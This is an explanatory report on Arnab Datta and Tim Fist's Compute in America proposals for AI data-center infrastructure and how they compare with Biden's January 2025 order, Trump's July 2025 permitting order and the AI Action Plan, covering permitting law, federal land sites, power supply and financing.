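# Arnab Datta's Compute in America proposals and US AI infrastructure policy in 2025

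## The proposals, the submissions and the order of events

Arnab Datta directs infrastructure policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. In 2024 and 2025, he and a colleague, Tim Fist, published *Compute in America*, a series of papers proposing that the US government help companies build very large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States and ask them for much stronger security in return. "Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI models. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure (the January order) on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. Donald Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025. The same day, he signed Executive Order 14318 on federal permitting of data centers (the July order), and his administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended federal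 actions on AI.

Some of what the two presidents did resembles what Datta and Fist proposed. But many people in Washington were working on the same problem then, so the resemblance alone cannot show who influenced whom. The dates help because they rule out some routes of influence. Direct evidence that officials had read or used the papers would also help.

### Datta, Fist and their institute

Datta came to AI from energy policy. He is a lawyer who worked for Senator Michael Bennet and clerked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to his IFP biography. He is also managing director of policy implementation at Employ America, an economic policy research group, according to *Tim Fist and Arnab Datta on the Race to Build AI Infrastructure*, a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier, Fist and colleagues, 2025).

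In late 2023 the two organizations published a joint series by Datta on next-generation geothermal energy, which uses drilling and fracturing techniques from the oil and gas industry to draw power from hot rock. One part, written with Skanda Amarnath of Employ America, explained how federal policy helped bring about the shale gas boom. Datta discussed this history again in ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview he and Fist gave after *Compute in America* was complete. The government shared drilling costs with a company called Mitchell Energy, gave tax credits and price relief to unconventional gas, and from 2005 put some drilling through the lightest level of environmental review. Low interest rates also helped. Datta's proposals for data centers also include shared risk and lighter review.

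Fist directs emerging technology policy at IFP. IFP's *Tim Fist* page lists earlier jobs as a machine learning engineer and as head of strategy at an AI hardware company, followed by a fellowship at the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank.

### The three parts of *Compute in America*

IFP's *Compute in America* (2024), which announced the series, set out three goals: build AI computing infrastructure in the United States, use next-generation energy to do it, and speed up work on technology that protects AI from theft. Brian Potter wrote part one, on the engineering of AI data centers. Fist and Datta wrote the other two parts.

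Part two, which IFP published in October 2024 as *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States*, is mostly a forecast. It is the source of the series' central number, a single AI cluster of five gigawatts (GW) by 2030. A cluster is a group of linked computers that work on one task, such as training a model, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

Fist and Datta note that the computation used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. A developer can absorb some of that growth without a bigger cluster by running the machines longer or keeping them busier. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, but OpenAI trained it on a cluster only six times as fast, because the run lasted 95 days instead of 15 and the chips spent more of their capacity on useful work. Both methods have limits. Perfect use of the chips would cut the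 required speed by a factor of 2.5 at most. Longer runs could cut it by a further factor of 4.4, up to a length of about 14 months, after which a developer would do better to wait and start with newer hardware. Together they come to a factor of 11, enough to absorb about 18 months of growth. After that, the clusters have to grow. Fist and Datta expected the largest ones in 2030 to hold about a million chips.

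They also estimated that AI data centers worldwide would need 130 GW more power by 2030, while total American generation would grow by only 30 GW. They concluded that, on that path, companies would have to build most new AI capacity abroad. The estimates they collected vary widely, with one from Goldman Sachs as low as 20 GW, so the conclusion depends on the higher figures.

They turned to remedies only at the end of part two. They suggested that the federal government could designate "special compute zones" in places such as former coal sites. It could speed up permits for on-site power plants there, share the cost of promising energy technologies with companies, and tie these benefits to minimum security requirements. This short passage already contained the whole bargain of federal help in exchange for security, but it named no statute or agency. About two weeks before the presidential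 election, they promised a full plan for "the next administration".

IFP published the plan in February 2025 in part three, *Compute in America: A Policy Playbook* (the playbook). By then, a Special Compute Zone had come to mean a region where the federal government helps speed up construction of clusters of at least 5 GW, in return for security commitments from the companies that build and use them. Fist and Datta wanted the zones to eventually total tens to hundreds of gigawatts across the country.

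Their case for the exchange rests on a market failure. Defenses that could stop the best state-backed hacking groups are expensive, and AI companies are racing one another, so a company that pays for them while its rivals do not will fall behind. Each company therefore spends too little, even though the public would bear much of the harm if a foreign government copied a powerful model and used it against the United States. The companies most want Washington to make access to energy faster and easier, so the government should offer quicker permits and help with financing in exchange for better security. In June 2024 IFP had listed energy and security as separate goals; the two later papers made security a condition of the help with energy. The trade can work only if the help is worth more to a company than the security costs it, and if the company cannot get the same help without conditions.

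Much of the plan relies on two federal laws. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they take major actions, which covers data centers and power plants on federal land or with federal funding. An agency can shorten the process with a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that it has found to need no detailed study. The Defense Production Act (DPA) gives the president power over industry for national defense. Title I lets him give certain orders priority, and Title III lets him finance production.

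The playbook's five actions are these:

1. The president appoints an AI data center czar to coordinate the agencies and work with industry.
2. Agencies review federal land and existing energy assets, such as coal plants near retirement, for places that could host a zone.
3. The president uses the DPA to move turbines and transformers for data centers up the queue, to lend money, and to shorten environmental permitting.
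4. Agencies write new categorical exclusions, so that federal loans can reach a project during design and other early work that does little or no physical harm.
5. Agencies launch security programs, such as test attacks on data centers and background checks for their staff, while companies meet demanding federal standards.

### What came before what

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 10, 2024 | IFP announces *Compute in America* |
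| October 23, 2024 | IFP publishes part two |
| January 14, 2025 | Biden signs the January order |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump takes office |
| February 3, 2025 | IFP publishes the playbook |
| March 15, 2025 | IFP sends its ideas for the AI Action Plan to the White House |
| July 23, 2025 | The administration publishes the AI Action Plan; Trump signs the July order and revokes the January order |

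The playbook appeared twenty days after Biden's January order, so the published version cannot have shaped it. If IFP influenced the order, it did so through part two, older work or private contact. Fist and Datta wrote much of the playbook as a response to the order. They credited Biden with "many of the basic steps" toward multi-gigawatt clusters, but said that the order lacked a full plan for permits or equipment shortages, that it required clean power, and that its security requirements were too weak. They asked Trump to issue a new order that would fix all three problems.

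Part two is the most obvious candidate, since it came out twelve weeks before the order and contains the central trade. Fist later told ChinaTalk that a core part of the order "ties assistance around loans and permitting to strong security requirements". But the two documents differ on where to build. The order centered on building on land owned by the Defense and Energy Departments, whereas Fist and Datta used former coal sites as their example in part two and brought up federal land mainly as a place to lease for geothermal power.

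The White House also seems to have been moving already. In October 2024 Fist and Datta wrote that "some moves like this are already under consideration", and pointed to a White House meeting where leaders of AI labs, data center firms and utilities had discussed a federal task force on AI infrastructure and nationwide help with permits. It seems at least as likely that both sides were responding to the same pressures as that one borrowed from the other.

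Going by the dates, the proposals could have influenced the Trump administration's measures. Officials had more than five months to read the playbook and four to read the letter that followed it, though they also had many other things to read.

### The submission to the White House and other filings

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan. IFP (2025) replied with a letter dated March 15 (the IFP submission). It covers six areas, starting with data centers and including open source AI, immigration and export controls. IFP numbers the letter's twelve recommendations in its web edition, and Special Compute Zones are number one.

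That part condenses the playbook to about two pages. It keeps the 5 GW minimum, the argument from market failure, all five actions and some of the legal detail, including the sections of the NEPA regulations on emergencies and classified information. The letter's pages on data centers leave out the playbook's criticism of Biden's January order, do not mention the order at all, and contain no request for a new one. They only list what the government should do. The fifth action is also blunter in the letter, where it begins with the instruction to "tie federal assistance to security requirements". In the playbook, it was a set of new security programs, and the conditions on federal aid were spread through the argument.

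IFP submitted the letter in its own name and listed no authors. It includes the web edition among Fist's publications, which suggests that he contributed to it. Datta's role is less clear, though the section summarizes a paper he co-wrote. A notice on the first page lets the government reuse the contents "without attribution", so an official could have copied a whole paragraph into the Action Plan without crediting IFP. The lack of a credit in the plan is therefore weak evidence that the letter had no effect.

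IFP's submission was one of 10,068 comments that the White House received and later published, according to the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit whose own comment IFP had featured in a public database of the responses. At least one other think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, made a request close to the playbook's main one. Its *Developing an AI Action Plan* urged the administration to replace Order 14141 with an "analogous" order, and argued that the need for power was urgent enough to justify national security exemptions. Trump replaced the order in July, as more than one group had recommended.

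Fist (2025) also testified before the House science committee on April 8, at a hearing on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In *Compute in America*, a talk that the AI safety group FAR.AI posted on May 31, Datta (2025) again proposed faster energy permits for companies that meet AI security standards. In June, IFP responded to a White House request about research strategy. A shorter version of the zones proposal appeared under Fist's name alone in rebuilding.tech's *The Techno Industrial Policy Playbook 2025* (2025), a collection that IFP co-published.

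In its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), the Department of Energy asked how companies might build AI data centers on its sites, with replies due by May 7. The request would have suited the proposal especially well, but no reply from IFP has been found. Researchers at the RAND Corporation replied and published their comments as *Locating AI Data Centers on DOE Land* (2025).

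### Contact and credit

The ChinaTalk interview is the best evidence of contact between Datta and the people who wrote the January order. The third guest, Ben Della Rocca, had been director for technology and national security on Biden's National Security Council. He said he had led the White House's work on AI infrastructure and developed the order.

The host, Jordan Schneider, asked why a national security official had spent his time on energy permits. Della Rocca answered that leadership in AI would increasingly depend on where companies could build fastest. He said that the computation needed for leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year, and that training runs would soon need gigawatts of electricity even after gains in efficiency. His White House colleagues had also come to see AI as important for national security, the economy and science. His answer is very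 close to the argument of part two. But Della Rocca attributed the growth rate to "publicly available statistics", and anyone who started from those statistics would have predicted gigawatt clusters without help from IFP.

Della Rocca did not credit the institute with any part of the order. The only proposal of Fist and Datta's that he singled out for praise was the czar, which he raised at the end to support his own point that the work would need strong White House leadership, and the paper containing that idea came out after his order. Fist and Datta claimed no credit either, although Fist could easily have done so when he described how the order linked federal help to security. Nobody asked Della Rocca whom he had consulted, so his silence should not count for much. The interview shows that the three men were in friendly contact by early 2025, but not whether they had spoken before January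 14.

The proposals could have reached the Trump administration through Dean Ball, but there is no record of contact. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Ball, then an adviser at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, as the plan's primary staff drafter. The Washington Examiner's *A Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook for the US*, an article on the collection that contains Fist's chapter, mentions him directly after its passage on Special Compute Zones. He could easily have come across that proposal, but nothing public shows that he used it.

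No statement has surfaced in which IFP, an official of either administration or a journalist credits the institute with the January order, the July order or the infrastructure part of the Action Plan, and no denial has surfaced either. Think tanks often claim this kind of credit. The *2025 Year in Review* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another research group, says the group's recommendations were "reflected in" the Action Plan's provisions on location verification, meaning ways to check where an AI chip is. But IFP had also asked for chips with location features in its March letter, so two institutes sent the White House much the same idea and one of them claimed the result. Whether an institute claims credit is therefore weak evidence of whether it influenced a policy.

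## Federal land and environmental permitting

Biden's January order focused on land that the Defense and Energy Departments already controlled. Datta and Fist thought this solved one permitting problem but created another, and most of their legal proposals addressed the second.

### The January order's sites

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), required each of the two departments to identify at least three sites, "if possible", by February 28, 2025. Companies could lease these sites for data centers able to train the most advanced models. The departments had to invite proposals by March 31 and announce the winners by June 30. Agencies were to aim to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025. Construction was to start by January 1, 2026, and the data centers were to run at full capacity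 by the end of 2027.

Companies would own what they built, pay market rent for the land, and cover the cost of the agencies' environmental reviews. The departments were to favor sites near high-voltage lines with spare capacity and away from waters covered by federal permit rules.

On this calendar, agencies would have had only six months between choosing the winners and issuing the permits. Biden's order dealt with this mainly by starting the environmental work early. While companies were still writing proposals, the Defense Department would study the environmental effects common to AI data centers, and each site's review could then build on that study. Agencies also had to assign staff to these reviews and try to finish consultations on endangered species within 90 days. Datta and Fist's complaint that the order had no comprehensive plan for permits therefore seems a little harsh, because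 it did have a plan, although every project remained open to full review and to lawsuits.

### The trade-off

Della Rocca, who led the work on the order, told ChinaTalk that federal sites had a "huge value proposition" because developers could bypass many state and local land-use rules. He acknowledged that developers would face more federal permitting but expected agencies to complete it quickly. Fist was less confident. He said that NEPA applies automatically to a project on federal land, whereas a private project on private land may avoid it if it needs no federal money or permit.

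NEPA requires an agency to study a project's environmental effects, but not to choose the least harmful option. Opponents therefore usually sue over the quality of the study. If they win, a court can stop the project while the agency does more work on the study, and they can then sue over the new version. Datta and a co-author, James Coleman, had earlier called this cycle the "litigation doom loop".

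How long an environmental review takes depends heavily on its type. The playbook cites a 2014 Government Accountability Office report, which put the average time for a full environmental impact statement at 4.6 years in 2012. At the Energy Department, a categorical exclusion typically took one or two days. The department's median contractor cost for a full statement was $1.4 million.

### What Datta and Fist proposed

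The mildest proposal in Compute in America was to use more categorical exclusions. Under the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, agencies can adopt these exclusions from one another, so the Defense Department could use one that the Energy Department had written for energy storage on previously disturbed land. A data center would still have to comply with other environmental laws, such as the Clean Water Act, and a reactor would still need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

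Datta and Fist also wanted new exclusions for early project spending. The playbook gives the example of a company seeking a federal loan for a small nuclear reactor. The company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design, siting and licensing before construction. Some of these costs qualify for the loan, but the Energy Department cannot pay out any money until the NEPA review is complete, which in practice means waiting for the nuclear regulator too. If the project fails before then, the company bears the whole loss, although the loan program exists partly to share that risk. They proposed that the department exclude work such as design and minor drilling from detailed review and release the loan in stages. They noted that the Agriculture and Interior Departments already had exclusions for routine financial transactions.

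Other proposals were more aggressive. One would use NEPA's emergency provision, which lets an agency work out a substitute for the normal review with the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. The Defense Department had used this provision in 1990, during the Gulf War. Another provision lets agencies withhold environmental documents on classified projects from the public, which Datta and Fist noted would make it harder for opponents to sue. They also proposed using an exemption in the Endangered Species Act that allows a project to go ahead, whatever its effect on protected species, if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security.

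Datta told ChinaTalk that he did not want people to think the plan was about "getting out of environmental rules". He said it was meant to streamline procedure and make lawsuits less likely. That description fits the exclusions, but the endangered species exemption would remove a substantive protection.

The most far-reaching proposal used Title III of the DPA. The president would find that AI data centers were important for national defense and lend money to build them or their power plants. Title III allows such lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law". Datta and Fist argued that NEPA's procedures were probably among those limitations, so an agency could shorten the review of a high-priority project or waive it. They thought the same clause might let the government override state environmental rules and local zoning. If they were right, a developer on private land could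 avoid local control without becoming subject to NEPA, and federal land would lose much of its advantage.

### The legal doubts

Nobody had used the DPA this way for data centers. Datta and Fist acknowledge in the playbook that waiving NEPA would be "a break from current practice", since federal regulations required review and DPA projects had always gone through it. They based their case on how courts had read similar clauses in other laws and on judges' tendency to defer to the government on national security. Both arguments are reasonable, but a court could still read this clause differently.

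Della Rocca objected that an agency relying on a weak legal argument to save time would invite more lawsuits, and that an injunction before construction could cause a longer delay than the one the agency had avoided. He therefore wanted agencies to follow the law very closely. Schneider, the host, had suggested that a lawsuit years later would hardly matter because the data center would already be running, but this holds only if the developer has been able to build it.

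The emergency and classified-information provisions that IFP's March letter cited were in the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations, which the council rescinded in early 2025. Datta pointed out in the interview that each agency still had its own NEPA rules, so agencies may have had similar options under those. Della Rocca added that the statute itself remained, and that courts might look to years of past practice to decide what it required.

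Datta accepted some of these limits. He said that changes made by the executive branch alone tend to be "more imperfect" than legislation, and he advised any president planning to use the DPA aggressively to seek political support first, even if the legal case was strong.

### What the July order adopted

| Measure | January order | Playbook and March letter | July order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal land for data centers | At least six sites, with dates | Review of land across agencies | Yes, with no number of sites or dates |
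| Borrowed exclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes, section 5(a) |
| New exclusions | Yes | Yes, mainly for early spending | Yes, section 5(b) |
| Presumption that smaller federal loans need no NEPA review | No | No | Yes, section 5(c) |
| FAST-41 permitting process | Federal sites only | No | Yes, section 6 |
| NEPA emergency and classified-information provisions | No | Yes | No |
| Endangered species exemption | No | Yes | No |
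| DPA lending "without regard" to other law | No | Yes | No |

The July order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), creates no zones and covers much smaller projects than a Special Compute Zone would have. A data center counts if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power, compared with the playbook's minimum of 5 gigawatts. It can then qualify for help based on its size, its cost, national security grounds, or designation by one of four cabinet secretaries.

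Section 5(a) of the July order gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that other agencies could borrow for these projects. This is the order's closest match to the playbook on permitting, and it has two older sources. The order cites the 2023 law that allows the borrowing, and three weeks before the playbook came out, Biden had given four departments 120 days for a similar task.

Under section 5(b), the Council on Environmental Quality coordinates the writing of new exclusions. An agency may rely on "any sufficient basis" it chooses, whereas Biden had told agencies to consider public comments first. Della Rocca's warning seems to apply, since an exclusion with little evidence is easier to challenge. The section would allow an exclusion for early spending but does not mention one.

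NEPA does not treat a federal loan or other financial aid as a major federal action if the agency has too little control over how the money is used. In Section 5(c), Trump told agencies to presume they lack that control whenever federal aid covers less than half of a project's total cost.

If a $10 billion data center received a $4 billion federal loan, the federal share would be 40 percent, so the presumption in section 5(c) would apply and the loan would need no NEPA review. The lender could then pay for early design work without waiting, as Datta and Fist wanted. With a $5 billion loan, the share would be exactly half, and the presumption would not apply. Section 5(c) helps most on private land because it covers only financial aid. If the company leased land from the Energy Department, the lease would be a separate federal action, and the department would still have to review it or find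 an exclusion that fits it.

The presumption may also conflict with the bargain Datta and Fist wanted. The more conditions an agency attaches to a loan, including security conditions, the easier it becomes for an opponent to argue that the agency controls the project.

Section 6 uses FAST-41, a process Congress created in 2015 under Title 41 of the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act. A federal Permitting Council coordinates the agencies that must approve a large project and publishes their schedule on a public dashboard. The council can first list a data center as a "transparency project", which makes the schedule public, and later move it into the full process. FAST-41 does not remove any review. Biden had also offered the council's help, but only for federal sites.

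Trump took a more conventional approach to endangered species than the playbook proposed. Section 8 directs agencies to hold a single consultation on common construction activities over the next ten years, and it does not use the national security exemption.

Section 9 of the July order directs the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites to developers and the Defense Department to lease land on military bases by competition. For the Energy Department's authority, it cites section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act, which the playbook also cites. The shared citation is weak evidence that the order drew on the playbook. Datta and Fist discussed part of that section, 161g, as a way for the government to acquire more land, and warned that any purchase would have to serve the act's mainly nuclear purposes, whereas section 9 concerns land the government already has. In April 2025, the Energy Department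 had already named 161g as its authority for leases, so the order's drafters did not need the playbook to find it.

The AI Action Plan covers many of the same topics. According to *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, the plan recommends new and borrowed exclusions, wider use of FAST-41 and the use of federal land for data centers and their power plants. It also suggests a nationwide permit under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, so that data centers would not each need their own. In January, Biden had asked the Army Corps of Engineers to look into nationwide permits for data centers. The plan's list of permitting actions does not include the DPA or the national security exemptions.

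### Who was in charge

Datta and Fist wanted their czar to have experience in government, energy infrastructure and business. The July order creates no such post and divides the work among several agencies. The Secretary of Commerce leads on financial support, the Council on Environmental Quality on exclusions, and the Permitting Council on FAST-41. The Environmental Protection Agency handles pollution rules, and three departments handle land.

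Trump chose David Sacks as "AI and Crypto Czar" in December 2024, before the playbook appeared. His role was broader than the AI czar job in the playbook. Sacks led the Action Plan, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq.

### Other people with the same ideas

In January 2025, three weeks before the playbook appeared, OpenAI proposed its own version of the zones, called "AI Economic Zones", in which governments and companies would work together to speed up permits for AI infrastructure. It repeated the proposal to the White House in March. The Foundation for American Innovation had asked for national security exemptions too. The Mondaq summary attributes the push behind the Action Plan to technology leaders who had campaigned for faster permits.

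Chilson and Smith (2025) submitted *Comment on Request for Information* to the White House on behalf of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, a day before IFP sent its letter. Their comment has the same notice about reuse without attribution as IFP's letter. The notice was probably standard wording, so officials could have borrowed from many of the comments without giving credit.

Neither the July order nor the Action Plan contains an exclusion for early spending or the proposal to use DPA lending to get around NEPA. The exclusion would have been better evidence of IFP's influence, because it was specific and absent from Biden's order.

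### What happened to the land

The Energy Department kept working on its sites after Trump replaced Biden. Its April 2025 request to companies covered 16 sites, including national laboratories, weapons facilities and two former uranium enrichment plants. The request cited an AI order that Trump had signed in January and did not mention Biden's, but it kept Biden's targets of starting construction by the end of 2025 and operating by the end of 2027. It also cited the department's earlier program for putting clean energy on former nuclear sites as a model for lease terms. The department therefore already had its own example of reusing nuclear land, though Datta and Fist had made a similar point using Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington State.

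Building on federal land would free companies from only some local control. The department told them to expect to follow state and local electricity rules, including those for connecting to the grid.

On July 24, one day after Trump signed the July order, the Department of Energy announced that it had chosen four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It must have done most of the selection work before he signed the order. The department asked for proposals for three of the sites in September, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025), and left Paducah for later.

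Progress after that was uneven. In March 2026 the department announced a project at Portsmouth, Ohio, which was on the list of 16 but not one of the four. In July it chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a $100 billion data center complex at Paducah with its own gas and battery plant, according to the Associated Press story *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026). The department said in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) that it expected about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

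The NNSA (2026), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, picked the contractor Amentum on July 20 to negotiate a lease in phases at Savannah River. The planned data center was 1 GW, a fifth of the playbook's minimum for a zone. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) gives the planned on-site power supply as 2 GW.

By then the administration wanted to use federal land both to build data centers faster and to "overcome growing local opposition" to them, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Datta and Fist had recommended federal land partly because "local control is limited" there.

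At Oak Ridge, by contrast, the department had decided by late August 2026 not to accept the proposals it had requested and had moved its attention to Ohio and Kentucky, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. Paducah and Savannah River had both missed the 2025 target for starting construction, since neither had a chosen developer until July 2026. There is no known signed lease for a data center at any of the four sites. There are also no known military leases under section 9(b) or new data center exclusions under section 5(b), for which the July order set no deadlines.

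## Power, equipment and financing

Datta and Fist thought the greatest obstacle to multi-gigawatt computing clusters was a shortage of firm power, which is electricity available at all hours and in any weather.

### Why the power has to be constant

Most of the cost of an AI data center goes into building and equipping it. IFP's playbook puts the capital cost of a whole data center using Nvidia H100 chips at about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year working life. Electricity costs about $552 a year per chip, about 5 percent as much. The electricity estimate assumes a price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, 80 percent use, and 25 percent extra electricity for overheads such as cooling.

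Idle chips are therefore a bigger financial risk to an owner than expensive power. If the power is off for 18 days in a year, the idle equipment wastes about $550 of capital per chip, which is as much as the chip's electricity costs for a year. An owner would be justified in paying double for electricity to avoid those outages.

Given these numbers, a data center needs a constant power supply, but not necessarily from a particular fuel. Datta and Fist accepted that enough batteries would also keep the supply constant. Della Rocca told ChinaTalk that solar panels with batteries could provide firm power and were faster to build, though hard to scale up in some places.

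The grid could not deliver this much power quickly. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, and construction fell from 4,000 miles in 2013 to about 500 miles a year. So many companies were considering power plants beside their data centers. Della Rocca doubted that they would soon find sites that could supply three to five gigawatts on their own. He added that a grid connection would let an owner sell surplus power. Datta agreed that transmission mattered, but said companies were leaving the grid because transmission lines were so hard to build.

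### The cost of uncertainty

Datta and Fist argue that the largest technology companies, despite having plenty of cash, need federal help to build power plants because of what they call the cost of uncertainty. If investors know that one project in ten runs a year late, they can ask for a slightly higher return to cover the risk. With a new kind of reactor, nobody knows the odds or cost of a delay, so investors demand a very high return or stay away.

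A power project usually needs equity from its owners, loans, and a customer who agrees in advance to buy the electricity. AI companies had mostly offered to be customers. Microsoft, for example, agreed to buy all the output of a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island for 20 years at above the market price. That was enough to justify the restart because the technology was proven. Such an agreement helps an untested design less, because the customer pays only for power delivered and someone else has to cover cost overruns until then.

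The playbook's example of a failure is NuScale, the first company to win US approval for a small modular reactor design. A group of utilities in Utah had signed up for 26 percent of a planned plant's output at $59 per megawatt-hour. (The playbook misprints the unit as kilowatt-hours.) Rising material prices and interest rates then pushed up the cost, and NuScale asked for a commitment to 80 percent of the output at $89. The utilities declined, and the project collapsed.

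Gas plants have the same problem to a lesser degree. A plant can take almost 20 years to pay for itself, while the chips it powers last about four. Each time the chips need replacing, their owner could move to a site with cheaper power and leave the plant behind. Fist expected gas to become obsolete within about ten years. If he is wrong about how fast competing power sources will improve, this risk is much smaller.

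Datta and Fist wanted the government to reduce uncertainty with faster permits and share the remaining risk through loans. They hoped AI companies would then invest early, as Amazon had done by putting $500 million into the reactor company X-energy. Their case seems strongest for delays that the government causes. When a design fails, a federal loan moves part of the loss from a wealthy company to taxpayers.

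### The clean power rule and its reversal

The January order stated as general policy that new AI infrastructure "must be matched with new, clean electricity generation resources". The lease terms for federal sites were more detailed, requiring a company to obtain enough new clean power, from sources that could deliver to its data center, to match the center's use hour by hour. Extra solar power at noon therefore could not offset use at midnight. Fossil fuel plants counted as clean if they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide and stored it permanently.

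Datta and Fist overstated the rule when they wrote that the order required data centers to run on "exclusively clean energy". The lease terms applied only on federal sites, so a company could still build a gas-powered data center on private land. On a federal site, the company had to match its electricity use with new clean supply, but the order did not forbid it to draw on the ordinary grid.

Their objection was sound in practice, though. An ordinary gas plant could not meet the lease terms, and Fist told ChinaTalk that companies did not have time to add carbon capture.

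| Power source | January order's lease terms | Playbook | July order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas without carbon capture | Did not count as clean | Main source in the near term | Turbines and pipelines named |
| Coal | Counted only with 90% capture | Old plants could stay open or convert | Equipment named |
| Nuclear | Counted | Longer-term source | Equipment named |
| Geothermal | Counted | Longer-term source, able to grow fast | Equipment named |
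| Solar and batteries | Counted | Part of the mix | Not named |

Trump revoked the clean power rule with the rest of Biden's order. Besides the fuels in the table, the July order covers "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources", meaning plants that can run steadily and increase output when needed. The list is not exhaustive, and four cabinet secretaries can designate other projects, so a solar plant with batteries might still qualify.

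Datta and Fist got what they had asked for on gas. They wanted an "all of the above" policy, but the July order leaves solar and batteries off its list. It also goes beyond their proposal by giving coal equipment the same standing as geothermal. They had described coal as highly polluting and noted that the 74 plants due to retire by the end of 2029, which total 35 GW, could not power the whole buildout. The order also covers factories, so a company that makes turbines or transformers can qualify for the same help as a data center.

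Trump had other reasons to drop the rule. On his first day in office, two weeks before the playbook appeared, he declared a national energy emergency and complained of an "intermittent energy supply". The Foundation for American Innovation also asked the White House to strike the clean energy and carbon capture requirements, and in the same recommendation called for "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of 5 GW or more. The foundation probably took that name from IFP, which had used it in October 2024, but officials could have picked up the idea of striking the requirements from either group.

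### Fifteen hundred wells

Datta was most enthusiastic about next-generation geothermal power. The playbook works through a hypothetical 5 GW supply in a single region by 2030. The wells are grouped in sets of three. One sends cold water into fractured hot rock, and two bring hot water back up to make electricity. Each set produces 10 MW, so the region would need 500 sets, or 1,500 wells.

At three wells for every 10 megawatts, 5 GW of geothermal power would require 1,500 wells, or 300 a year for five years. The playbook estimates that the oil and gas wells drilled in five shale regions over the previous five years would have supported more than 130 GW of geothermal power, which implies about 39,000 wells at the same ratio. It also estimates that 61 percent of oil and gas workers have skills they could use in geothermal work.

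The example assumes that the rock will yield the expected heat, that developers can raise the money, and that each set of wells will produce no more than the current 10 megawatts. The last assumption is cautious, but the first two are big ones. The example's output would be about 1,400 times that of Project Red, a pilot by the geothermal company Fervo that produced 3.5 megawatts. Counting wells also leaves out the power plants above them, which need their own turbines. The example makes a good case that drilling capacity would not be the limit, but it does not show that 2030 was realistic. Della Rocca expected this kind of geothermal power only after 2028, though he thought conventional geothermal could help sooner.

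Biden's order directed the Interior Department to designate at least five "priority geothermal zones", by March 15, 2025 if possible, and to handle permits there first. The department also had to study the environmental effects of geothermal plants in general, look for exclusions from environmental review that it could adopt from other agencies, and help developers lease land that already had oil and gas leases or mining claims.

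Trump's order revoked these instructions and replaced them with little more than the words "geothermal power equipment" in a list. Geothermal has kept some official support since then, and by October 2026 the Energy Department had a Hydrocarbons and Geothermal Energy Office. But when Trump used the DPA for energy in spring 2026, he gave coal, gas and oil their own categories, while geothermal had to compete in a general category.

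### Turbines and transformers

Companies also faced long waits for equipment. In early 2025 IFP reported that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, was sold out beyond 2030. IFP based this partly on a social media post and interviews with two industry experts. Della Rocca put the wait for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, at two and a half to three years.

To speed up deliveries of power equipment under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the government would give a contract a priority rating, and the supplier would have to fill that "rated order" before its other commercial orders. If a utility is next in line for a turbine and a data center has a rated order, the data center gets the turbine first. Datta and Fist would have extended the priority to parts and materials, such as the silicon steel in transformer cores. Because a rating alone does not increase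 turbine production, data centers would save much of that time by making other customers wait longer.

Schneider worried that a president could use this authority to give every turbine to a favored company. Datta replied that when Congress renewed the act, it could add safeguards and fund power for data centers.

Biden's order included measures to address a transformer shortage, contrary to Datta and Fist's claim that it contained no "tools or recommendations" for the coming shortages. It told three departments to consult American manufacturers about what data centers on federal sites would need. The Energy Department was to publish yearly forecasts of supply and demand. It could also buy transformers and sell them later, so that manufacturers would have enough certain demand to justify expanding. Agencies had to check whether their loan programs could support producing grid equipment, and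 the Commerce Department had to recommend steps against supply chain risks.

Their criticism is stronger for gas turbines. The order's energy and supply chain sections don't mention turbines or use the DPA. Most of Biden's tools would have worked slowly, by encouraging manufacturers to expand, whereas the DPA's Title I could help a particular project immediately.

### Loans and tax credits

Under Biden's order, AI companies were to pay for their own infrastructure, including new power plants. Datta and Fist wanted the government to lend more, especially under section 1706 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which lets the Energy Department finance the reuse of old energy sites. A retired coal plant is attractive because it is already connected to the grid. In his May 2025 talk, Datta said these loans could pay to convert a coal plant to gas, since gas emits less carbon.

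Section 3 of the July order directs the Commerce Department to launch an initiative to support qualifying projects financially, but the order does not mention section 1706. The support could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. These could address much of what Datta and Fist called the cost of uncertainty, but section 3 sets no budget or deadline and does not prioritize untested technologies, which need the help most.

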